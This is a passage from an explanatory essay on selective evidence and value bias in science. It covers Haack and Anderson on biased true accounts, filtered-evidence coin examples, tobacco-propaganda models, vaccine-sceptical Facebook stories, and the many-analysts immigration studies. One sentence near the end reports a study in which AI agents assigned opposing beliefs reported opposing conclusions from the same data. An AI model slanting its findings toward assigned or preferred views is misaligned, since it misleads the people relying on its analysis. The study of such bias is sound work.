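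The other side can reply that nobody compares a belief with the bare fact. People use standards of evidence to decide that something was an error, and groups with different standards may disagree about whether there was an error at all. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe WHO's advisers as mostly hospital clinicians who were reluctant to rely on evidence other than randomised trials. The scientists who disagreed with them were often chemists and engineers who trusted measurements of how particles move. In March 2021, a review commissioned by WHO still drew no firm conclusion about airborne spread, although many of these scientists thought the question was settled. This shows that recognising a correction depends on shared standards, so it matters who sits on an advisory committee, but it doesn't follow that the virus spread differently for the clinicians and the engineers.

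Standards themselves can also be criticised. Jimenez and colleagues complain that doctors classed many diseases as droplet-borne without substantial proof, but accepted that tuberculosis was airborne only after two years of experiments on guinea pigs. Whichever side one takes on COVID-19, a standard that demands much stronger proof of one answer than of its rival isn't impartial unless there is a good reason for the difference.

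The consequences of being wrong might provide such a reason. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) concluded that the country's initial guidance on infection control was flawed because it assumed that the virus spread by contact and failed to consider how far it also spread through the air. Rayo's news story of the same title reports that the inquiry recommended that future guidance treat every plausible route as possible until there is enough evidence against it. This rule doesn't favour any plausible route in advance, but it does put caution ahead of saving money, and a hospital manager who has to pay for the respirators may want to know how much evidence is "enough".

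## Can an account be biased if every statement in it is true?

A history book could contain only true statements and still give readers the wrong idea of what happened, because those statements may be an odd selection. People often call such a book biased. In the 1990s the philosophers Susan Haack and Elizabeth Anderson disagreed about whether explaining what is wrong with it requires value judgements.

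### What values can't show

In the Partisan Review essay *Knowledge and Propaganda*, Haack (1993) argued against letting political values decide which theories scientists accept. One example is whether men's hunting or women's gathering mainly fed prehistoric communities. Some feminist philosophers had argued that the evidence often can't settle which theory is right, and that feminist values may then properly influence the choice. Haack replied that scientists who lack enough evidence should suspend judgement until they have more, because choosing the answer that suits their politics treats a claim about what is desirable as evidence about what is true.

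Anderson discussed this objection in *Knowledge, Human Interests, and Objectivity in Feminist Epistemology* (1995). The argument Anderson attributes to Haack goes roughly like this:

1. To justify a theory is to give reasons for thinking it true.
2. A value judgement is never a reason for thinking a theory true.
3. So value judgements can't help to justify a theory.

Step 2 is easy to confuse with false claims. Roush (2007), in *Constructive Empiricism and the Role of Social Values in Science*, accepts Haack's point but thinks it holds only in a narrow form, that preferring something to be so is no evidence that it is so. Preferences can still affect how things are. A town may have a swimming pool because its residents wanted one. A survey showing that they wanted one may be evidence that they have one, but someone who thinks pools are a waste of money can use that evidence just as well.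 Roush also points out that values can bias people, which affects whether their reasons are good.

Anderson can accept all of this, because her quarrel is with step 1.

### The whole truth about what?

Witnesses in court promise to tell the truth and the whole truth. Nobody could literally tell the whole truth, but a witness who mentions that the defendant left the house at nine and omits that the defendant came back at ten with a knife has plainly broken the promise. So the whole truth has to be relative to a question. Anderson suggests that a theory should be a fair sample of the truths that bear on its question. One way to test this is to ask whether adding the omitted truths would point to a different answer.

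If this is right, truth isn't enough to justify a theory. Its defenders also have to show that its truths are representative, and a critic can reject the theory as biased without finding a false sentence in it.

Anderson's example is *The Secret Relationship Between Blacks and Jews*, published in 1991 by the Nation of Islam, an African American religious and political movement. The book alleges that Jews played a special role in Atlantic slavery, and cites many examples of Jewish merchants and slaveholders as evidence. Historians have also criticised its accuracy, but Anderson's argument would hold even if every example were correct.

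The book says, for instance, that Jewish merchants took part in the slave trade. This is true, and one of the best known was Aaron Lopez of Newport, Rhode Island. But the historian Eli Faber later found that Lopez had backed 21 slave ships in a period when Newport sent 347 to Africa, and Christians backed most of the others.

It is also true that some Jews in the American South owned many slaves. "The Slave Trade and the Jews" (1994), by the historian David Brion Davis, gives figures for 1830. About 45,000 slaveholders in the South owned at least twenty slaves, and 120 of them were Jewish (roughly 0.3%). About 12,000 owned at least fifty, and 20 of those were Jewish (less than 0.2%).

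Defenders of the book have also used the 1830 census to argue that Jewish households in the South were more likely to own slaves than white households in general. Davis's figures don't refute this, because Jews were also a tiny part of the population. But Southern Jews lived mostly in towns such as Charleston, where most white households owned slaves, while many other white Southerners were poor rural farmers. To find out whether being Jewish made a difference, one would have to compare Jewish households with their white neighbours. Whatever that comparison shows, Davis's figures suggest that slavery in the South would have been almost exactly as large without any Jewish slaveholders.

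None of this context contradicts the examples in the book. It only removes the impression they create when they stand alone.

### Why impartial and not neutral?

Anderson asks historians to be impartial, which means judging rival answers by standards that don't favour any of them in advance. *The Secret Relationship* fails this test because it looks for slaveholders in one group only. A similar search for Anglican slave traders could have filled many more volumes, and the book's own method would then have led to the conclusion that Anglicans played an even more special role.

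Asking for neutrality would be a mistake. People care about who took part in slavery largely because slavery was a terrible wrong, and they want to know who was responsible. This value judgement is why an account of slavery should say how many people each group enslaved but needn't say what hats the slaveholders wore.

An impartial account doesn't have to be neutral in its effect either, since the figures for everybody should make readers think much less of the book's thesis. Like Weber, Anderson lets values help determine which facts an account has to include, but not which answer those facts support.

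### Could Haack call it bad evidence?

Haack could reply that the book's fault is a failure of evidence and has nothing to do with values. *Defending Science* (Haack 1999) provides the basis for this reply by comparing evidence to a crossword. How reasonable an entry is depends on how well it fits its clue and the entries that cross it, how reasonable those entries are, and how much of the crossword is complete. Similarly, how well supported a claim is depends partly on how much of the relevant evidence someone has taken into account. A book about a *special* Jewish role implicitly compares Jews with other people, but provides evidence only about Jews.

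If the authors went looking for Jewish slaveholders, they would have found plenty whether or not Jews played a special role. Under the definition of bearing, their long list should therefore hardly change anyone's mind, just as the missing parallax shows nothing if the stars are too far away. This objection doesn't depend on condemning slavery, and one could also make it about a book on the special role of Jews in the button trade.

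In an essay in Partisan Review, Haack accepts that people often overlook relevant evidence, and that scientists sometimes recognise evidence as relevant only after political pressure has shaken them out of a prejudice. But Haack denies that this makes relevance itself a political matter, and calls that inference the "passes for" fallacy. The fallacy starts from the true premise that what passes for evidence often isn't evidence, and concludes that the whole idea of evidence is humbug.

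Like Kitcher, Haack thinks scientists want significant truths, not just any truths. But *Defending Science* separates standards for judging evidence from guidelines for conducting inquiry. A guide to growing roses will mention horse manure, while the judges at a flower show have no reason to. Similarly, a scientist needs to think about significance when choosing what to study, but not when judging whether the evidence shows a claim is true.

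This answer seems good enough for *The Secret Relationship*. It would probably still work if the book contained only the list of names and left out the thesis, since readers would infer the thesis anyway and the list would be poor evidence for it.

It works less well for an account that doesn't suggest anything false. A 400-page biography of a Virginia planter might describe his garden and his letters in detail, and mention in one accurate sentence that he enslaved two hundred people. The evidence for each statement is excellent, and readers aren't misled about how many people he enslaved. Someone who objects that the biography leaves out most of what mattered about his life is making a value judgement. Haack could say that the biographer chose a poor question and answered it well. Anderson could say that readers expect a biography to answer a better question, so this one isn't a fair account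 of the man. They would still disagree about whether to call this a failure of *justification*, but both could agree that more evidence about the garden wouldn't fix the problem.

### Three heads out of ten

*Filtered Evidence*, a page on the rationality forum LessWrong, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Yudkowsky (2007) gives an example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and at first both are equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. Yudkowsky asks how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

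Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin is biased could be almost anything, because it depends on how the reporter chose which flips to mention. Zack Davis (2019) works out two cases in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*.

Suppose the reporter had decided before the first flip to report the 4th, 6th and 9th, whatever they turned out to be. Each head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads (2/3) as from one that favours tails (1/3). The odds start at 1:1, and three heads multiply them by

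2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Odds of 8:1 mean a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89, that the coin favours heads.

Now suppose the reporter mentions every head and nothing else. The listener can then work out that the other seven flips were tails. Each tail is half as likely from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails, so the ten flips together multiply the odds by

2³ × (1/2)⁷ = 8/128 = 1/16.

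Odds of 1:16 mean a probability of 1/17, or about 0.06.

A third reporter is more like a propagandist. This one wants people to believe that the coin favours heads, and always names exactly three heads if there are at least three to name. A coin that favours heads will produce at least three in ten flips about 99.7% of the time, but a coin that favours tails will do so about 70.1% of the time. The probability that it favours heads is then

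0.997 / (0.997 + 0.701) ≈ 0.59.

The same true report is strong evidence for heads in the first case, strong evidence for tails in the second, and rather weak evidence for heads in the third. Carnap's requirement of total evidence explains why. The listener knows that three flips landed heads and that this person chose to report them, and has to take both facts into account.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with a game show. A contestant knows that money is behind one of three doors and picks door 1. The host then opens door 2, which is empty. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, there is a 2/3 chance that the money is behind door 3, so the contestant should switch. If the host always opens door 2 no matter what is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching is a mistake.

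Listeners can even learn from when a speaker stops. In an essay, Yudkowsky imagines someone hired to argue that a particular box contains a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave things out. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky says that each new point should make the listener more confident, but that this confidence should fall sharply when the arguer stops, because it is then clear that there was nothing more to say.

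*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against using this as an excuse to ignore anyone with an agenda. People who already know both sides of a dispute have no reason to think that an opponent's argument is hiding facts that support their own side, so a fact that counts against them still counts even if the opponent had a motive for mentioning it. The danger of being misled is much greater for people hearing about a subject for the first time and from one side only.

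### When nobody can work out the filter

Davis points out that someone who knows how a truthful reporter selects facts will never be misled by the selection, but someone who is wrong about it can be badly misled. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, ten thousand flips will produce about a hundred tails. A reporter whom everyone trusts to be impartial could list those hundred tails and convince people that the coin almost always lands tails.

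Comparing many reporters may not solve the problem. If one person leaves out the tails, their reports will look different from everyone else's. But if a whole community punishes people who mention tails, its members may all leave them out, including those who would prefer to be honest. Davis suggests that people in this position should at least disclose what they are leaving out, so that others can allow for it.

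People usually have to guess how a reporter chose what to mention. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the reporter picked three flips at random in advance or reported every head. If the listener then hears about three heads, they should put the probability that the coin favours heads at about 0.51, because the report is almost equally likely from either coin when averaged over the two methods. But there are far more than two methods. Ten flips can come out in 1,024 ways, and for each of these a truthful reporter could mention any of 1,024 combinations of flips, including none at all. The number of possible rules for choosing what to mention therefore has more than 3,000 digits.

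In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski argues that faster calculation alone wouldn't solve the problem. To know exactly what a statement shows, a listener has to know why the speaker made it, which in the worst case could require knowing everything else the speaker might go on to say. Demski argues that in a rich enough subject, such as mathematics, no reasoner who has to compute the answers can do all of this consistently.

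This is a good objection to the idea that an ideal listener could always undo the effects of selection. It matters less for a reader of *The Secret Relationship*, who needs only the rough idea that its authors looked for Jewish slaveholders and not others. But many filters are harder to guess, and a reader who doesn't know what a source left out may do better to find another source than to calculate what the first one shows.

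### How to mislead with good science

In 1954 a research committee set up by American tobacco companies sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers. The pamphlet emphasised studies that suited the industry and questioned the ones that linked smoking to disease. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test how well such a strategy could work if the industry shared only genuine results.

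Scientists in the model compare two treatments. They know that treatment A works 50% of the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55%, but they know only that it is either a bit better or a bit worse than A. In each round, those who think B is better try it a fixed number of times, share their results with colleagues, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Policy-makers do no research and start out doubtful about B. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on only those that happen to favour A.

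Nobody in this version of the model invents or hides a result. Yet in many simulations, the scientists became practically certain that B was better while the policy-makers became practically certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policy-makers' beliefs usually lagged only a little behind the scientists'.

The propagandist relies on other people's experiments giving misleading results by chance. If B works 55% of the time and a scientist tries it ten times, about 26% of studies will show more failures than successes. With twenty scientists testing B, the propagandist can expect about five misleading results in every round. If each scientist tries B a hundred times, only about 13% of studies will mislead, and with a thousand trials fewer than one in a thousand will. Weatherall and colleagues found that policy-makers were better protected when studies were larger, when the difference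 between the treatments was bigger, and when they heard from more of the scientists.

Adding more scientists often made things worse if each policy-maker still listened to the same number of them. The extra scientists produced more misleading results for the propagandist to collect, but the policy-makers didn't hear any more of the good results than before.

Time could work either way. The model treats a policy-maker's average belief in B as a tug of war:

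belief next round = (propagandist's effect) × (scientists' effect) × belief this round.

The propagandist's effect is always below 1 and the scientists' is always above 1. If their product is more than 1, a long scientific debate gives the policy-makers time to learn the truth, but if it is less than 1, a long debate gives the propagandist time to win.

In another version, the propagandist runs experiments and publishes only the convenient ones. With enough money for a thousand trials of B, the best plan is to run a thousand studies of one trial each. About 450 will fail, and the propagandist can publish those and withhold the other 550. One large study would almost certainly have favoured B, leaving the propagandist with no convenient result to publish.

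Even a well-meaning journalist can have a similar effect. When the policy-makers got all their news from a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, they accepted B more slowly. Equal time is neutral in one sense, but it gives half the coverage to a side with only a quarter of the evidence.

Weatherall and colleagues describe their policy-makers as rational, which seems generous because the policy-makers treat each result from the propagandist as if it had reached them by chance, the mistake Davis warns about. They also sometimes count a result twice, once when they hear it from the scientist and again from the propagandist. When the researchers removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the general pattern remained. The model can't show how much the pamphlet delayed action on smoking, since smoking was also a popular habit and tobacco companies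 gave money to politicians. It does show that sharing only real findings *could* have been enough to mislead people who didn't allow for how those findings were selected.

### The doctor in Miami

In January 2021 a newspaper reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine, and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating. Michigan Public (2021) described the article as factual and noted that it said nobody had found a link between the vaccine and the death. Nearly 54 million Facebook users in the United States saw the Chicago Tribune's version between January and March.

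*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) examines whether stories like this put more people off the vaccine than outright falsehoods did. It covers 13,206 links about vaccines that people shared on Facebook in early 2021. The researchers couldn't test every link on every user, so they ran experiments with a total of 18,725 people to measure how vaccine stories changed their intention to get vaccinated. They then used ratings by members of the public and machine learning to predict the effect of the links they hadn't tested, and multiplied each link's predicted effect by how often Facebook users had seen it.

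The unflagged stories were less persuasive than the ones fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation, but far more people saw them, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where Allen and Rand worked. People saw flagged links 8.7 million times, about 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of all vaccine links, according to VaccineNation. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that the Tribune story alone got more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined.

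| | Flagged as misinformation | Unflagged but vaccine-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect per view | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated fall in intention to get vaccinated, averaged over all US users | 0.05 percentage points | 2.3 percentage points |

The second effect is 46 times as large as the first. Facebook had about 233 million users in the United States, so 2.3 percentage points would be more than 5 million people. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate that about 3 million more people might have got vaccinated if nobody had seen the unflagged stories. The lower number makes sense, because people don't always do what they say they intend to do.

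These estimates need some caution because the experiments measured what people intended just after seeing a story, not whether they later got vaccinated. Nobody knows how well the results apply to someone scrolling past a link at home. The study also covered only links, so it missed rumours that people typed out themselves. Fact-checkers can't read everything, so some of the unflagged stories may have contained falsehoods. The 46-fold difference is therefore not a comparison between all lies and all truths, although the most popular story does seem to have been accurate. The gap in exposure is so large that the conclusion would probably hold despite fairly big errors in the estimated effect per view.

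The Tribune headline could mislead readers even though it was true. Your Local Epidemiologist's *How should we address stories of death after vaccination?* reports that the researchers found headlines about young, healthy people who died after vaccination often failed to mention how rare such deaths were, or how uncertain it was that the vaccine had caused them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 million people have had the vaccine, and that 1 in 200,000 apparently healthy people dies unexpectedly in any two weeks. About a hundred of them would then die within two weeks of their injection even if the vaccine were harmless. Newspapers could find such a death whether or not the vaccine was safe, so we learn little about its safety when they find one. They don't run headlines about the millions of people who felt fine two weeks later, just as the third coin reporter never mentions tails.

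The death still had some bearing on whether the vaccine was safe. The doctor died of a rare clotting disorder, and a rare illness soon after an injection is more suspicious than a heart attack would be, so the authorities had good reason to investigate. In April the newspaper added the medical examiner's finding that there wasn't enough evidence to say whether the vaccine had contributed.

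## Do people with different views draw different conclusions from the same facts?

Readers of the story about the doctor in Miami were missing facts that would have put the death in context. But people who have the same facts may disagree too. In the experiment with burglars and homebuyers, students remembered different details of the same story, but nobody asked them to draw a conclusion. Researchers can test whether people's views affect their conclusions by giving many people the same evidence and question, then comparing their answers.

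### One hypothesis and 1,253 models

In a many-analysts study, researchers separately analyse the same data to see whether they reach the same conclusions. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes one with 161 researchers in 73 teams. The teams tested the well-known hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social programmes. They all received immigration figures for 31 countries and the same international surveys, which had asked people whether the government should be responsible for such things as health care, housing and jobs.

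Each team first reproduced an earlier study that had found no clear effect, then designed the tests it thought best and submitted its plan before running them. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result.

Seventy-one teams produced estimates from 1,253 statistical models. A little more than half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, for a total of 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, found support for it in 23, and said in 12 that the data couldn't test it.

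To try to explain the spread, Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 features shared by several teams, from the choice of countries to the researchers' experience and attitudes to immigration. Differences in research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. Altogether, 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained.

The teams also interpreted their results differently. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions, so two teams with similar estimates could still disagree about what those estimates implied about the hypothesis.

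In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, the sociologist Per Engzell (2023) argues that this is less alarming than it sounds, because the teams could choose among six kinds of social programme and at least two measures of immigration, and so were testing several hypotheses. Immigration might reduce support for public housing but not for pensions. Two estimates showing this would not contradict each other, just as the poor and rich households' different rates of inflation do not. Most of the estimates were also close to zero, as in the earlier study. In *Reply to Mathur et al*, the organisers conceded to other critics that they should have paid more attention to the size of the effects.

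Engzell adds that much of the variation was between models from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, attribute 11.2% of the total variance to differences between teams, and argue that these differences matter because the teams reached opposite conclusions. But the figure limits how much of the variance the teams' values could explain. A team's members and their politics are the same for all of its models, so their politics can't explain why those models give different estimates.

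### Did the teams find what they wanted?

Breznau later looked again at the role of politics with the economist George Borjas. Before any of the researchers analysed the data, the organisers had asked them whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used the answers to classify the teams. They counted a team as pro-immigration if more than half of its members had chosen 5 or 6, and any other team as anti-immigration if at least one member had chosen 1 or 2 (nobody had chosen 0).

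| | Pro-immigration | Moderate | Anti-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 31 | 31 | 9 |
| Average estimate | 0.014 | −0.008 | −0.019 |
| Difference from moderate teams after adjustment | +0.027 | – | −0.057 |
| Average referee score | −0.33 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

A positive estimate means that support for social programmes rises with immigration. After adjustment for team size, statistical skill, experience of the topic and academic discipline, the pro-immigration teams' estimates were on average 0.085 higher than the anti-immigration teams' (standard error 0.031). That difference is enough to move an estimate from the 16th percentile to the 63rd. Before this adjustment, 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'.

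One possible reason Breznau and colleagues didn't find this in 2022 is that their main analysis compared teams with different politics but similar models. If politics affects the results by affecting which models people choose, that comparison removes the effect, just as you would underestimate the benefits of the contraceptive pill if you left out its effect on pregnancy. Borjas and Breznau therefore didn't adjust for the choice of model. The earlier adjustment can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 2022 paper also compared politics with results directly and found no significant association.

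Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge the survey questions into one measure of support
- whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly net arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for similarities among people surveyed in the same country and year
- whether to include every available country
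- whether to include the 2016 survey

None of these choices looks political, and no single one mattered much. But only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of choices that gave the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest. When Borjas and Breznau replaced each estimate with the average for its combination, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.058, or 68% of the original 0.085. With another measure of the teams' politics, the share was 54%.

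Some of this may come from the method. With 58 combinations and only 71 teams, some combinations probably had very few users, and if only one team used a combination, its average is just that team's result. The data also don't show how the teams made their choices. Researchers may have tried several models and kept the one they liked, or stopped looking once a result made sense to them.

The referee scores came from other participants, who rated descriptions of the models without knowing who had built them or what results they produced. Teams with moderate views scored highest. Strong views may lead to worse research, but the referees may also simply have preferred conventional designs, which tended to show no effect. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional design could be closer to the truth.

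### Four teams out of 71

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), they argue that the link between politics and results depends on a coding error, which in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results went against the hypothesis of ideological bias.

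The problem involves the adjustment for academic discipline. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was only 0.033 before any adjustment, and allowing for discipline accounts for most of the increase to 0.085. Such an increase could be legitimate, since dividing the kidney patients by stone size also revealed something that the overall figures hid. Suppose sociologists favour immigration more than economists do, but also tend to use methods that give lower estimates. Comparing all the teams might then hide an effect of politics that comparing sociologists with each other would reveal. But someone has to give a reason to think that the disciplines do differ in this way. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, which quotes the critics at length, reports their complaint that Borjas and Breznau never explained why discipline should hide the link between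 politics and estimates.

Borjas and Breznau compared teams that had the same detailed combination of disciplines, so a team that was alone in its category couldn't affect the estimated influence of politics. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding so that the four teams counted, the influence of politics was no longer statistically significant. It was also indistinguishable from zero when they used the outcome measure and weighting from the 2022 paper.

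Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of the analysis, and politics had a significant effect in 88.2% of them, by a fairly lenient standard (P < 0.10). Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found no significant effect in 81. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two similar ones. These results depend heavily on which versions each side thought reasonable. If hundreds of versions share a disputed assumption, their agreement doesn't support that assumption. Borjas and Breznau did vary the disputed assumption to some extent. Their *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) describes two other ways of coding discipline that gave similar results.

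In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Breznau and Borjas call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see no need to correct their conclusions. In a preprint of the reply, they add that Auspurg and Brüderl have checked more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which suggests that the checkers may be biased too. But that record wouldn't show that Auspurg and Brüderl are wrong about these four teams. They may also have picked studies that already looked doubtful, which would make the record less surprising. As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no correction or retraction.

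If including four more teams makes the result disappear, it is weak evidence that politics biased the research, whether or not the original coding was an error. Borjas and Breznau had themselves called their findings exploratory, because the original experiment wasn't designed to test for ideological bias, and had warned that nine anti-immigration teams were too few to detect an effect reliably. But the critics haven't shown that the researchers were unbiased either, since with so few teams on one side, even a fairly large bias might not be statistically significant.

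### Why a spread of results doesn't show that values caused it

Analysts may get different results because they are answering different questions. In the study that popularised giving many analysts the same data, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Their results ranged from modestly negative to strongly positive. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, explain the criticism that the question was vague. Some analysts apparently looked for a simple association between skin tone and red cards, while others tested whether racial bias caused the cards. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data with a precise question, and the results varied only within a narrow range.

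Even with a precise question, analysts may treat missing answers differently, choose different statistical methods or make mistakes. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025) describes a way to separate some of these causes, in which 146 teams did the same task three times, first with few constraints, then with a shared research design, and finally with data already cleaned for them. If the teams' results vary less once they all have the same cleaned data, differences in cleaning probably caused some of the earlier variation, whatever the teams' politics.

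The question about immigration may also have been unusually open. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 457 analysts re-examined one claim from each of 100 published studies. Of their 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Only 34% of the effect sizes were close to the original. Analysts may therefore agree that an effect exists but disagree about its size.

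A correlation between researchers' politics and their results would be better evidence than a spread of results alone, but it wouldn't show that the politics caused the results. Some researchers may have read studies which found that immigration weakens the welfare state, and those studies may have both turned them against immigration and taught them the methods they now use. Their politics and their estimates would then be correlated although neither caused the other. Nobody can rule this out by assigning researchers their politics at random, but AI agents can be assigned beliefs. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes agents that were assigned opposing beliefs and often reported opposing conclusions from the same data.

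It also isn't obvious what result a supporter of immigration would want. A reader pointed out in a comment under the blog post that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they think it might *reduce* support for social programmes. The researchers' attitudes to immigration were barely correlated with their belief in the hypothesis (−0.08).

Agreement among researchers doesn't show that values had no influence on their conclusions. If nearly all of them share a value, it could push all their estimates in the same direction. This is one reason Longino wants people with different perspectives to criticise one another's assumptions.

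### The same study with a different ending

Researchers can test whether political views affect how their colleagues judge a study by changing its reported findings. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments that did this. In 1975 Abramowitz and colleagues asked psychologists to review one of two manuscripts about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had higher well-being. In 2022 Finseraas and colleagues showed Norwegian researchers a fictitious study of relations between majorities and minorities, and varied its conclusion. Those who saw a left-liberal conclusion thought the research design was better than those who saw a different conclusion, although the design was the same.

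Here chance decided who read which version, so the difference in the ratings is good evidence that the conclusion affected how people judged the methods. But this effect may not have been wishful thinking. Someone whose bathroom scale shows they lost twenty kilos overnight should suspect the scale. Similarly, a psychologist with good reasons to expect activists to be happy could reasonably suspect a study that found the opposite. It is hard to tell from the experiments whether a reviewer wanted a result or expected it.

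### Missing weapons and mounting deaths

In *Same Facts, Different Interpretations*, Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007) repeatedly surveyed students at the University of Illinois early in the Iraq war, asking separately what they believed had happened, how they interpreted it, and what they thought of the war. As the war went on, Democrats and Republicans both recognised that more American soldiers had died and that nobody had found the weapons of mass destruction that had been the main official reason for invading. But Democrats were more likely to call the losses large and to conclude that Iraq hadn't had the weapons, while Republicans were more likely to call the losses moderate or small and to think that Iraq had moved, destroyed or hidden the weapons.

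Gaines and colleagues asked these questions separately, so they could see that the two sides agreed about the facts but disagreed about the war. If the researchers had asked only for opinions, they might have concluded that Republicans hadn't heard the news.

Whether American losses in Iraq were "large" depends on what they are compared with. American deaths there passed a thousand in September 2004, which is few compared with about 58,000 in Vietnam but many compared with the few hundred in the Gulf War of 1991. A Democrat and a Republican could accept both comparisons and still disagree about which one matters.

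Whether Iraq had the weapons, on the other hand, is a claim with a right answer, and the failure to find any bears on it. How strongly it does so depends on background assumptions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two students start out 80% confident that Iraq had the weapons. One thinks they would be easy to hide, so that a search would have a 50% chance of missing them. The other puts that chance at 10%. If the search finds nothing, their confidence should become

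(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) ≈ 67%

and

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) ≈ 29%.

Both should become less confident, but they now disagree about the weapons because they disagree about how easy it is to hide them. More evidence can help resolve this disagreement. In autumn 2004, the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that it had found no evidence of stockpiles in Iraq at the time of the invasion. Anyone who still believed the weapons were hidden was probably mistaken, and calling the belief an interpretation doesn't change this.

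Two students who agreed that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction might still disagree about what this implied. One might think the war was therefore a mistake, and the other that removing Saddam Hussein justified it anyway. They would be disagreeing about values, or about the likely consequences of leaving him in power, and searching further for weapons would not settle either question.

### Credit for good news and blame for bad

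The students in Illinois who followed the war could choose their own news, so differences in what they had read may explain some of their disagreement.

 

In *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan-Motivated Reasoning*, the political scientist Martin Bisgaard (2019) reports four experiments, run in more than one country, that randomly assigned people to receive good or bad news about the economy. Supporters and opponents of the government both changed their beliefs about the economy to fit the news. But supporters held the government more responsible when the news was good than when it was bad, and opponents did the reverse. When some of the experiments let people answer in their own words, they came up with reasons that suited their side.

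A government may have a lot of control over the economy or very little, but it looks suspicious that supporters' answers depended on the news they received. Because supporters received good or bad news at random, the two groups should have been much alike, so the news itself probably caused the difference.

A supporter with good reasons to think that the government's policies are sound could argue that a bad year is more likely to have some other cause, such as a rise in the price of oil. An opponent could say the same about a good year. So people with different starting beliefs can reasonably assign credit and blame differently, and the experiments don't prove that loyalty alone explains the difference.

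But this defence has a limit, because a bad year should make both supporters and opponents think a little less of the government, even if each can put some of the blame elsewhere. Suppose a bad year has a 30% chance under good policies and a 50% chance under bad ones. A supporter who was 80% confident that the policies were good should be only about 71% confident after a bad year, and an opponent who was 20% confident should drop to about 13%. Someone who credits the government with every good year and blames every bad one on the price of oil will never learn from the economy that its policies are failing.

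## Can science stay value-free if values select its facts?

Scientists can be as loyal to a government as the people who excused it for a bad year. The value-free ideal doesn't ask them to give up their loyalties, only to keep contextual values out of certain parts of their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows Max Weber in distinguishing four stages at which values might affect science:

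- Scientists choose a problem.
- They gather evidence about it.
- They accept a hypothesis as the answer.
- People publish and apply the results.

According to the standard defence of the value-free ideal, values may influence which questions scientists study but not what they conclude. A government may fund research on whether the death penalty deters murder because voters care about crime, but a researcher shouldn't conclude that it does just because she approves of the death penalty. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, gives a political argument for this separation. In a democracy, elected institutions should decide the country's aims, and if scientists mixed their own moral views into their findings, a small number of experts would partly decide those aims instead.

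This defence covers the selection made when someone picks a question. But researchers also select facts at the second stage, when they gather evidence. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, defends the objectivity of science but warns that someone who wants to hide an effect can choose a method known to be unable to detect it. A drug company that follows its patients for only a month won't find a cancer that takes ten years to develop, though everything it reports about that month may be true.

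### Do the stages come one after another?

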